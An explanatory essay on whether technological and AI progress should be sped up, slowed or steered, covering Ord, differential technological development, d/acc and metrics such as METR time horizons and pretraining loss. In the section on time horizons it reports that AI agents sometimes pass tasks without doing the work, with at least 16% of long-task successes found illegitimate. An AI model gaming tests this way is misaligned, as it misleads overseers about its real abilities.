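Jones's planner gives up some chance of survival to become richer. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether progress is worth having sooner even when people don't knowingly make that trade. He imagines a short burst of progress that puts everything a year ahead of schedule, including science, wealth, laws and moral attitudes. If life generally gets better over time, people in almost every later year would be better off. Ord accepts this, but points out that humanity will end one day, and that the benefit depends on whether the end also comes a year sooner.

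Suppose humanity has only four years left, and the quality of life in those years would be 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Progress a year ahead, end date fixed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| Progress a year ahead, end also a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | none | 90 |

If something like an asteroid or the death of the sun ends humanity, the end date is fixed, so people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the higher quality of the last year. But if progress itself brings the end sooner, for example by using up resources or leading to an invention that soon kills everyone, people skip that year and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears less music.

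A permanent rise in the speed of progress can do more damage than a single jump ahead by one year's worth of progress. If a particular invention ends humanity, people who progress twice as fast reach all the same living standards before it, but have only half as long to enjoy each.

Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad or say which kind of end is more likely. The historical evidence that progress has improved life can't settle the matter, because it says nothing about whether progress is also bringing the end closer. If p is the chance that the end date is fixed, the expected gain from moving forward a year is

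p × (quality of life in the final year) − (quality of life now).

If life in the final year is ten times as good as life today, progress is worth advancing as long as p is above 10%. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. The argument requires some confidence that the distant future will be very good and that a fixed end is reasonably likely. Natural disasters alone probably won't cause such an end soon, since the risk from them is so small.

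One reply is that progress might postpone humanity's end by shortening exposure to state risk, as in the model where speed lowers risk. Ord's second case corresponds to transition risk. He would be delighted if someone showed that progress makes humanity last longer. But he says this would be a different argument from the usual one about better lives, and its supporters can't simply assume that progress has this effect.

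Someone who cares less about later generations could also accept an earlier end in return for better lives now. Ord finds this troubling, because it makes progress attractive only by neglecting the people who would lose from it. Cowen can't easily argue this, since he rejects giving later generations less weight. To defend faster growth, he needs to show either that growth doesn't affect when the end comes or that it makes civilisation safer.

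One reader of Ord's essay argued that stopping progress would be dangerous, because societies rarely stand still and a declining one would be more vulnerable to natural disasters and war. Ord agrees that progress may be better than stagnation even if it eventually leads to humanity's end. He also considers the claim that the world is most stable when its economy grows steadily at 3–5% a year. If that is true, speeding up growth might be good at 2% but bad at 5%. This is one of the few arguments in which the growth rate itself matters, though it supports a moderate rate, not the highest possible.

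Another reader thought that factory farming causes so much suffering that the present year has negative value. Skipping the year would then be a benefit, provided progress eventually ends factory farming. Ord replied that this could well be correct, though it is very different from the usual case for progress. Few advocates of progress would want to argue that the world currently does more harm than good.

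In all of these cases, everything advances together, which real policies can hardly achieve. Faster progress in medicine or in keeping peace might lengthen humanity's future, while faster progress in weapons might shorten it. Ord concludes that if advancing everything would be harmful on balance, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. He suspects those parts might include much of the scientific, technological and economic progress that advocates of faster growth most want.

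## Steering the direction of technology instead of its speed

People could speed up the development of vaccines and slow that of weapons, rather than change the pace of all progress at once as in Ord's examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development. According to the encyclopedia article *Differential technological development*, he proposed it in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

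### Bostrom's principle

Wen (2024), in *Differential technology development*, quotes Bostrom's principle that people should "retard" dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". Bostrom thinks it matters when, by whom and in what circumstances a technology is developed, as well as whether it is developed at all.

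Timing matters so much to Bostrom because he conjectures that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, supports this with cases such as Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. These cases are weak evidence because they include only inventions that somebody eventually built. But if the conjecture is even roughly true, refusing to invent something only delays it, and people can still influence what protection exists when it arrives.

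*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) made the principle more practical for governments and research funders. It distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three classes that reduce it. Most of the examples below come from Sandberg, a co-author.

| Class | How it reduces risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at a power station, electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
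| Defensive technology | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts, airbags, vaccines |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power, replacements for chemicals that damage the ozone layer |

A protective technology has to be used as well as invented, as the locks on nuclear weapons show. American engineers developed the locks in the 1960s so that nobody could fire a weapon without a code. The armed forces resented the locks and were slow to install them, and Sandberg reports that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

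Sandbrink and his co-authors say that their approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. They find that both are "sometimes viable". The published version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps this cautious conclusion.

### Why the order matters

Imagine two inventions, a tool that lets anyone design a deadly virus and a vaccine that works against every such virus. While the tool exists without the vaccine, the chance of catastrophe is about 1% a year. If the tool arrives in 2030 and the vaccine in 2040, the chance of catastrophe over the decade is about 9.5%. If the vaccine arrives in 2030 and the tool in 2040, such viruses pose no risk. Both scenarios have two inventions in ten years, so someone who measured only the pace of invention couldn't distinguish them.

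Suppose the first of these worlds had doubled the speed of all its research in 2020. The tool would have arrived in 2025 and the vaccine in 2030, and the shorter gap between them would have halved the risk. Bringing only the vaccine forward by five years would also have halved the risk, and bringing it forward by ten would have removed the risk.

Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before they invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. He also suggests that if people had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, some might already have been living on other planets when nuclear war became possible. The rocket example is far-fetched because settling another planet takes much more than a rocket. The vaccine example is better, since people in China were inoculating against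 smallpox by 1549 and may have started centuries earlier.

### When danger outruns protection

Speeding everything up together can lower state risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with a short example how badly an unbalanced acceleration can turn out. They make the hazard the product of technology A, which is dangerous, and a factor x, which falls as policies and protective tools improve:

δ = A × x, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2)

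Protection improves on its own fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. A higher k means faster technological development. For any k below 1, adding up the hazard over all future time gives

X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1 / (1 − k).

| k | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0% |

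None of these worlds grows explosively. At k = 1, technology improves by the same amount in every period, so its growth rate falls towards zero. Civilisation is still certain to end, because the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t. Growth in that world would never be fast enough to cross a warning threshold.

The same example can also separate speed from direction if we start from k = 0.5 and double the speed of technology, protection or both, replacing t with 2t in the formula for each one we speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't make this comparison.

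| What runs twice as fast | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| Technology and protection | 1.00 | 37% |
| Technology only | 2.57 | 7.6% |
| Protection only | 0.81 | 44% |

Doubling the speed of technology halves cumulative risk if protection speeds up too, and raises it by 29% if protection doesn't. Technology grows at the same rate in both cases, so we can't tell from its growth rate whether the acceleration is safe. That depends on how fast the danger develops compared with the protection. Speeding up only the dangerous part of technology changes its direction, so speed and direction are partly the same question.

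Whether faster research brings protection sooner depends on the kind of protection. A treaty takes years to negotiate however good the laboratories are, while the biology that helps people design viruses also helps them design vaccines. In the abstract of their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list faster technological solutions as one of two ways development can lower risk, so they don't treat protection that arrives on a fixed schedule as the normal case. They also say in the 2024 draft that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce the danger of pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of research.

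### Has anyone steered technology before?

People have sometimes deliberately redirected technological change, though Polanyi thought governments might find it easier to control the rate of change than its direction.

Solar power is the best-known case. Its supporters wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they feared the fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, the price falls to about 11% of its starting level after ten doublings, when manufacturers have shipped about a thousand times as many modules. Governments can help this along by paying for the early doublings, when solar power is too expensive to compete, until the price falls enough for ordinary buyers to take over.

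This doesn't show how much of the fall was due to policy. Many industries have similar curves, including some that nobody was trying to steer, and solar power might eventually have become cheap without subsidies. But that could have taken decades longer, and differential development is meant to bring such technologies sooner.

In a 2012 paper on the environment, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues offered a theory of why such support can be temporary. They modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs. Researchers tend to improve whichever is already more profitable, so dirty technology keeps its lead. If the two inputs are close enough substitutes, a temporary tax and research subsidy can move researchers to clean technology, and they stay there once it has caught up. Delaying these policies makes the eventual switch slower and more expensive.

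Governments used both parts of Bostrom's principle to protect the ozone layer. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* notes that Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that turned out to destroy ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments restricted such chemicals while companies developed replacements, and the ozone layer has been recovering for decades. But the treaty came more than half a century after Freon. Its success is encouraging for problems that do their damage slowly, but much less so for a technology whose first failure could be impossible to recover from.

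Governments have occasionally acted in advance. A United Nations protocol of 1995 banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used one in battle. The Red Cross said this was the first such ban since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. Other bans have failed, such as America's attempt to stop strong encryption from spreading in the 1990s. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decisions. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. By these standards, AI is a mixed case, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but a great many people want the results.

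Acceleration can also work on a large scale. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but he calls them bad examples because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was driven by an arms race. Air filters and vaccine research have rarely had that kind of backing.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, turned differential development into a broader political programme. He shares much of Verdon's enthusiasm for technology and thinks that delaying it by even ten years would be very harmful. But he writes that "not just magnitude but also direction matters", and he doesn't expect companies pursuing profit to choose the right direction by themselves.

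His name for the programme, d/acc, stands for several things at once, including defensive and decentralised acceleration. He wants people to develop technology that makes it easier to protect than to attack, in four areas:

- physical resilience, such as local supplies of food and power that would keep people alive if a war cut long supply chains
- biology, such as air filtering, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local laboratories can make
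- computer security
- information, such as tools that help people with different politics agree on which claims are false

Buterin adds decentralisation to Bostrom's principle. A government could also make the world safer by watching everyone all the time, but Buterin thinks the people in charge would then become the main danger. Defensive technology reduces the need for such control. If everyone can filter the air and get a vaccine within a month, for example, a government has less reason to lock people in their homes. Buterin points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it remain free and decentralised.

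Buterin supports his optimism with cases like the ozone layer and London's smog, in which one generation of technology caused a problem and the next one fixed it. Each time, people could see the harm and had years to respond. These cases don't cover the kind of AI catastrophe he worries about, in which nobody would be left to build the next generation of technology.

Buterin partly accepted this about a year later in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He says the most compelling criticism came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous technology. He proposes two ways to do this. The milder is to make the people who use, offer or develop AI legally liable, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into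 while doing catastrophic harm. Owners of power stations and biology laboratories would then have a strong reason to secure them.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to allow more time to develop defences. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so nobody could exempt an army's chips. He calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

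Steering has therefore come to include slowing, at least for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Buterin still prefers to build things where he can. In a 2026 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, he discusses "sanctuary technology", which would give people safety without taking away their freedom. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, his essay inspired the programme.

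### Waiting to learn about the harm

People can also steer a technology after its invention by deciding who adopts it first. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a very productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each industry either keeps its old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may one day cause a disaster, such as disinformation that undermines democracy. If it does, some industries using it cannot switch back, and the more the technology has improved, the more damage it does.

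Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. In their example, the probability begins at 20%, and if there is going to be a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without one lowers the probability to about 8%, and 40 years lowers it to about 3%. An industry should switch when

extra output now > μλη × loss from a disaster.

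Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The loss includes the future damage and the output the old technology would have produced. Industries switch in order of how much damage they could do, from least to most.

Surprisingly, if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth, a technology that improves faster should, beyond a certain date, have spread to fewer industries than one that improves more slowly. The table gives the best adoption times in the paper's example, calculated from its formula, with the old technology improving 2% a year.

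| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industries switch | After 18 years | After 9 years |
| Half have switched | After 35 years | After 48 years |
| All have switched | After 43 years | After 59 years |

A faster-growing technology is worth trying sooner in the safest industries, because it quickly becomes much better than the old one. In other industries, it is worth waiting longer, both because the possible damage grows along with the technology and because waiting sacrifices less of the benefit when growth is fast. At the paper's discount rate of 4%, output in 50 years is worth about half as much as output today if output grows 2.6% a year, but about 90% as much if it grows 3.8%. With the faster growth, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay hardly affects it.

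So a higher growth rate can itself be a reason for more caution. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, because otherwise the future would be infinitely valuable, so with a discount rate of 4% it doesn't apply to growth of 30%.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might be among the first to use AI because it can profit from AI that floods its site with disinformation. Taxing every industry at the same rate would slow them all but couldn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest also keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a fixed date, while the others use it freely.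 They see a similar idea in the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for uses such as running critical infrastructure.

Whether to delay a technology depends partly on how people learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same speed however many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from experience, they learn little by waiting, and it may be better to begin with a few industries that could easily switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this and suggest studying such experiments. The economist Gans finds that when harms are uncertain, legal liability afterwards often works better than restrictions in advance. That makes sense for harms that a company could survive and pay for, but not for an existential catastrophe, because nobody could sue afterwards.

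### Predicting what an invention will do

To steer technology, people have to know which inventions are dangerous, and they have often been wrong. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. Thomas Midgley's refrigerant seemed like an ordinary household convenience, but it damaged the ozone layer.

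Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier than others. Long before anyone could build a nuclear weapon, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. It is just as obvious that making a virus more contagious could lead to a dangerous accident. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually, since people can watch the early versions. Engineers are already replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break.

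Many technologies also help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security flaws is useful both to a bank and to criminals trying to rob it. The post *Beyond defensive technology* adds that an invention can upset the existing balance of power in favour of either side, which the labels "offensive" and "defensive" don't capture. Buterin answers that words like "freedom" also have unclear boundaries, and people still find them useful. He is right about clear cases such as air filters, which would be very hard to use in an attack.

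Sandberg warns that differential development is least likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because they have so many indirect effects. AI is one of these technologies, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI as a whole is defensive. People can instead ask whether a particular use of AI is defensive, or which research should come first.

### Who decides, and whether rivals follow

If some technologies should come before others, somebody has to choose the order, and there is no reason to think governments will choose well. Buterin expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Established companies may also use safety as an excuse to block competitors. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers wanted the ban.

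This objection applies more strongly to slowing technologies down than to speeding them up, because speeding up a protective technology doesn't require everyone to agree. Suppose ten organisations could each pay for a valuable vaccine project, and each has a 30% chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The same arithmetic makes restraint harder. If ten laboratories could each carry out a disastrous experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40%. Philosophers call this second problem the unilateralist's curse, and Sandberg points out that the same effect is a blessing when the project is good.

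Rivalry between countries makes restraint even harder. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how governments may rush to use a risky technology because they know competitors could benefit from using it first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts that countries may never coordinate well enough to delay every dangerous technology. It argues that delaying AI alone could still reduce total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous, but that the delay shouldn't last for centuries. Eventually, another year of safety research would reduce risk by less than another year without advanced AI would increase it, because someone might develop a different dangerous technology in the meantime.

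A country that builds better defences doesn't have this problem, since it is safer whether or not its rivals copy it. But nobody yet has a reliable defence against a hostile superintelligence, so building defences, the easy half of Bostrom's principle, may not be enough for that danger.

### Speeding up protective AI

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that many more people should work on speeding up the uses of AI that reduce existential risk. Some of these uses, such as better forecasting and fact-checking, would help people see what is coming. Others would help them cooperate, for example by letting an AI inspect a rival's weapons without revealing any other secrets. A third group would address particular dangers through automated AI safety research, stronger computer security and earlier detection of new diseases.

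Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect extra effort to bring any important one forward by decades. It might gain only weeks or months for a product that investors already want, and a year or more for something that few people would pay for. They argue that even a small gain could matter, because a remedy might then arrive before the danger instead of after it. A head start also matters more when AI is improving quickly. If training runs keep growing about 4.5-fold a year, their computing power roughly doubles in six months.

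They suggest several ways to get such a head start:

- Researchers can collect the data that a model would need, such as records of how good safety research is done, so that the tool works as soon as models are capable enough.
- They can write tests that measure how well AI does the task, which gives developers a target.
- AI companies can reserve computing power for protective research.
- Someone can make a tool that already works easier to use, or persuade a cautious institution to trust it.

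The tools could also do harm. A small group might seize power and keep it by using AI that helps people coordinate. AI that makes promises binding could also make threats more believable, or commit humanity to decisions it later regrets. Some of the work would probably speed up dangerous research, because an AI that can design and run safety experiments can design and run most other AI experiments.

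The AI Futures Project made a very different proposal in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, so that the world is ready when it comes. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, this would hold back A while x continued to improve. It would work well for protection that doesn't depend on better AI, such as treaties, air filters and secure computers. But many of the tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe need more capable models, so a general slowdown would delay them along with the danger. People who want both the delay and the tools would have to slow the most dangerous research while continuing to improve what existing models can do for safety.

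## What could be measured or limited instead

Anyone who wants to slow dangerous AI research while leaving protective work alone needs some way to decide when the research is going too fast. Any figure they use for this should meet four requirements:

- It moves before the harm, early enough to leave time for a response.
- It tracks the cause of the harm, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
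- People can measure it reliably, and a company that dislikes the answer can't easily manipulate it.
- Somebody can act on it.

GDP growth clearly meets only the third criterion. Government statisticians publish it, and no AI company could fake it. But growth may accelerate only after Kokotajlo's point of no return, and Stanford's tracker still showed no decisive evidence of a transformation in November 2026. Because GDP adds all products together, a government that saw 30% growth wouldn't know what to slow down. Most of the alternatives measure AI itself.

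### How long a task AI can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by their time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model is usually several times faster.

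METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which number more than a hundred and mainly involve software. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at two-hour tasks 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. But on tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

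Horizons have been doubling about every four months. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Horizons grow about 6.9-fold a year at the first rate and 4.6-fold at the second, so the choice of tasks makes a large difference.

METR's measurements are also becoming less precise as models improve. By May 2026, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few hard tasks. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its new set had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. That interval covers nearly two doublings, or more than eight months of progress at the recent pace. AI agents can also sometimes pass a task without doing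 the work, and Metavert reports that at least 16% of successes on long tasks were found on review to be illegitimate.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Exponential progress continued on some tasks, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Naam found that the time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's figures predict.

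Time horizons are a reasonable guide to how soon AI could automate software work, including some AI research, but a much weaker guide to whether AI could help someone make a virus.

### Computing power and prediction

The computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, is available much earlier, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before starting it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and the European Union's AI Act both used thresholds of computing power to pick out models for closer attention. Hooker (2024) criticised this approach. Computing power doesn't determine how dangerous a model is, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

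Pretraining loss is closer to ability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss, L, is the average over a large amount of text. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = e^L

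A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and lower perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to use perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards. In November 2026, his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models over several years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) then analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. Standard scaling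 laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

This could be a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. But gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had problems scaling up pretraining for two years, and when it solved them, two years of delayed improvements arrived together. If so, the earlier rate was unusually low, and the sevenfold ratio is weak evidence of how fast loss will fall in future. The evidence published so far fits both explanations.

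Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress for years and then seen a sudden leap.

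Comparing losses between companies is harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is ln 16, or 2.77. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its average loss per token is 1.39. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

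### Why the doublings don't match

Loss has no useful doubling time, because it falls slowly towards a floor that depends on how unpredictable the text is. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. If C grows 4.5-fold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, it doubles ten times in about 4.6 years, and the part of the loss above the floor falls by only 29%. Over the same period, the time horizon of the same series of models could double about 13 times, at a rate of once every 131 days.

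Even measures of ability speed up by different amounts. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. It found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training may not have focused on that kind of work. Measures also diverged in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broader measures of capability didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

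Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the more basic difficulty is that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 60% on a test may be a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on the questions.

A chess program's progress can be linear on one valid scale and exponential on another. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points every year is improving at a constant rate in Elo, but its odds of beating a given opponent grow 78% a year.

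### Generation time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tracking generation time. When AI helps to build better AI, generation time is how long one round of that process takes. A round might consist of using one model to design and train the next.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If T is the length of a round and ability goes from A₁ to A₂ during it, then

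doubling time = T / log₂(A₂/A₁).

A one-month round that doubles ability has the same doubling time as a two-month round that quadruples it. The difference between the rounds matters for how explosive growth can become.

Real improvements come in rounds, whereas in the equation for hyperbolic growth every small improvement immediately speeds up the next. If each round takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity on any date, so the curve has no vertical asymptote.

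The table compares two invented cases, both starting from an ability of 2. In the first, every round takes six months and squares the AI's ability. In the second, every round adds 2 to its ability but takes half as long as the round before.

| Round | Six-month rounds: ability | Doubling time | Shrinking rounds: length | Ability | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 months | 6 months | 4 | 6 months |
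| 2 | 16 | 3 months | 3 months | 6 | 5.1 months |
| 3 | 256 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 8 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.75 months | 0.75 months | 10 | 2.3 months |

If the rounds keep shrinking, an infinite number of them fits into 12 months, so ability becomes infinite at the end of the first year. With six-month rounds, ability is still finite after a century, even though growth looks far more explosive and its doubling time shrinks faster.

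More generally, a vertical asymptote requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the improvements to add up to infinity. For the total time to be finite, generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote, however large each improvement is. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and even tiny improvements produce an asymptote as long as they add up without limit.

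According to the paper, generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes a model good. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens generation time, settle at a much faster exponential rate once that time can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

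Ruling out infinite growth is only mildly reassuring, because finite growth could still be extremely dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress. It is also impossible to confirm from a few months of data that growth is heading for a vertical asymptote. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks hyperbolic, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability never becomes infinite.

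Generation time is still worth knowing because it gives an early indication of how much faster AI development could become. The paper suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The companies would need a clear rule about what counts as one round of improvement, because many improvements overlap.

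The next table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure meets the four requirements. The measures include tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

| Measure | Moves before the harm | Tracks the cause | Hard to manipulate | Somebody can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Doubtful | Poorly | Yes | Hardly |
| Time horizon | Probably | Partly | Partly | Yes |
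| Training compute | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | Partly | Only with a shared test | Yes |
| Generation time | Yes | For AI that builds AI | Only with a clear definition | Yes |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | If testers run them early | Yes | Partly | Yes |

### Limiting the rate

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can now learn what goes wrong by studying today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would be useful.

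METR later examined how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI.)

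The most direct response would be to cap how much capability can rise in a month. Such a cap would restrict every way of improving a model, including methods nobody has thought of yet, but enforcing it would require a precise measure. METR's time horizon has recently grown about 17% a month, but the top of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly four times the bottom. That is too imprecise for an inspector to tell whether a company had kept to a monthly limit of 10%. A company could also save up improvements and release them slowly, so that its published models stayed within the cap while its internal ones exceeded it.

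Caps like Nardo's are attractive because computing power is much easier to check. Inspectors could count chips and monitor data centres. But a cap on the size of pretraining runs would leave companies free to do more reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining loss would have the same weakness, because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic is concerned, according to Lorica, that companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the delay finding better ways to train models.

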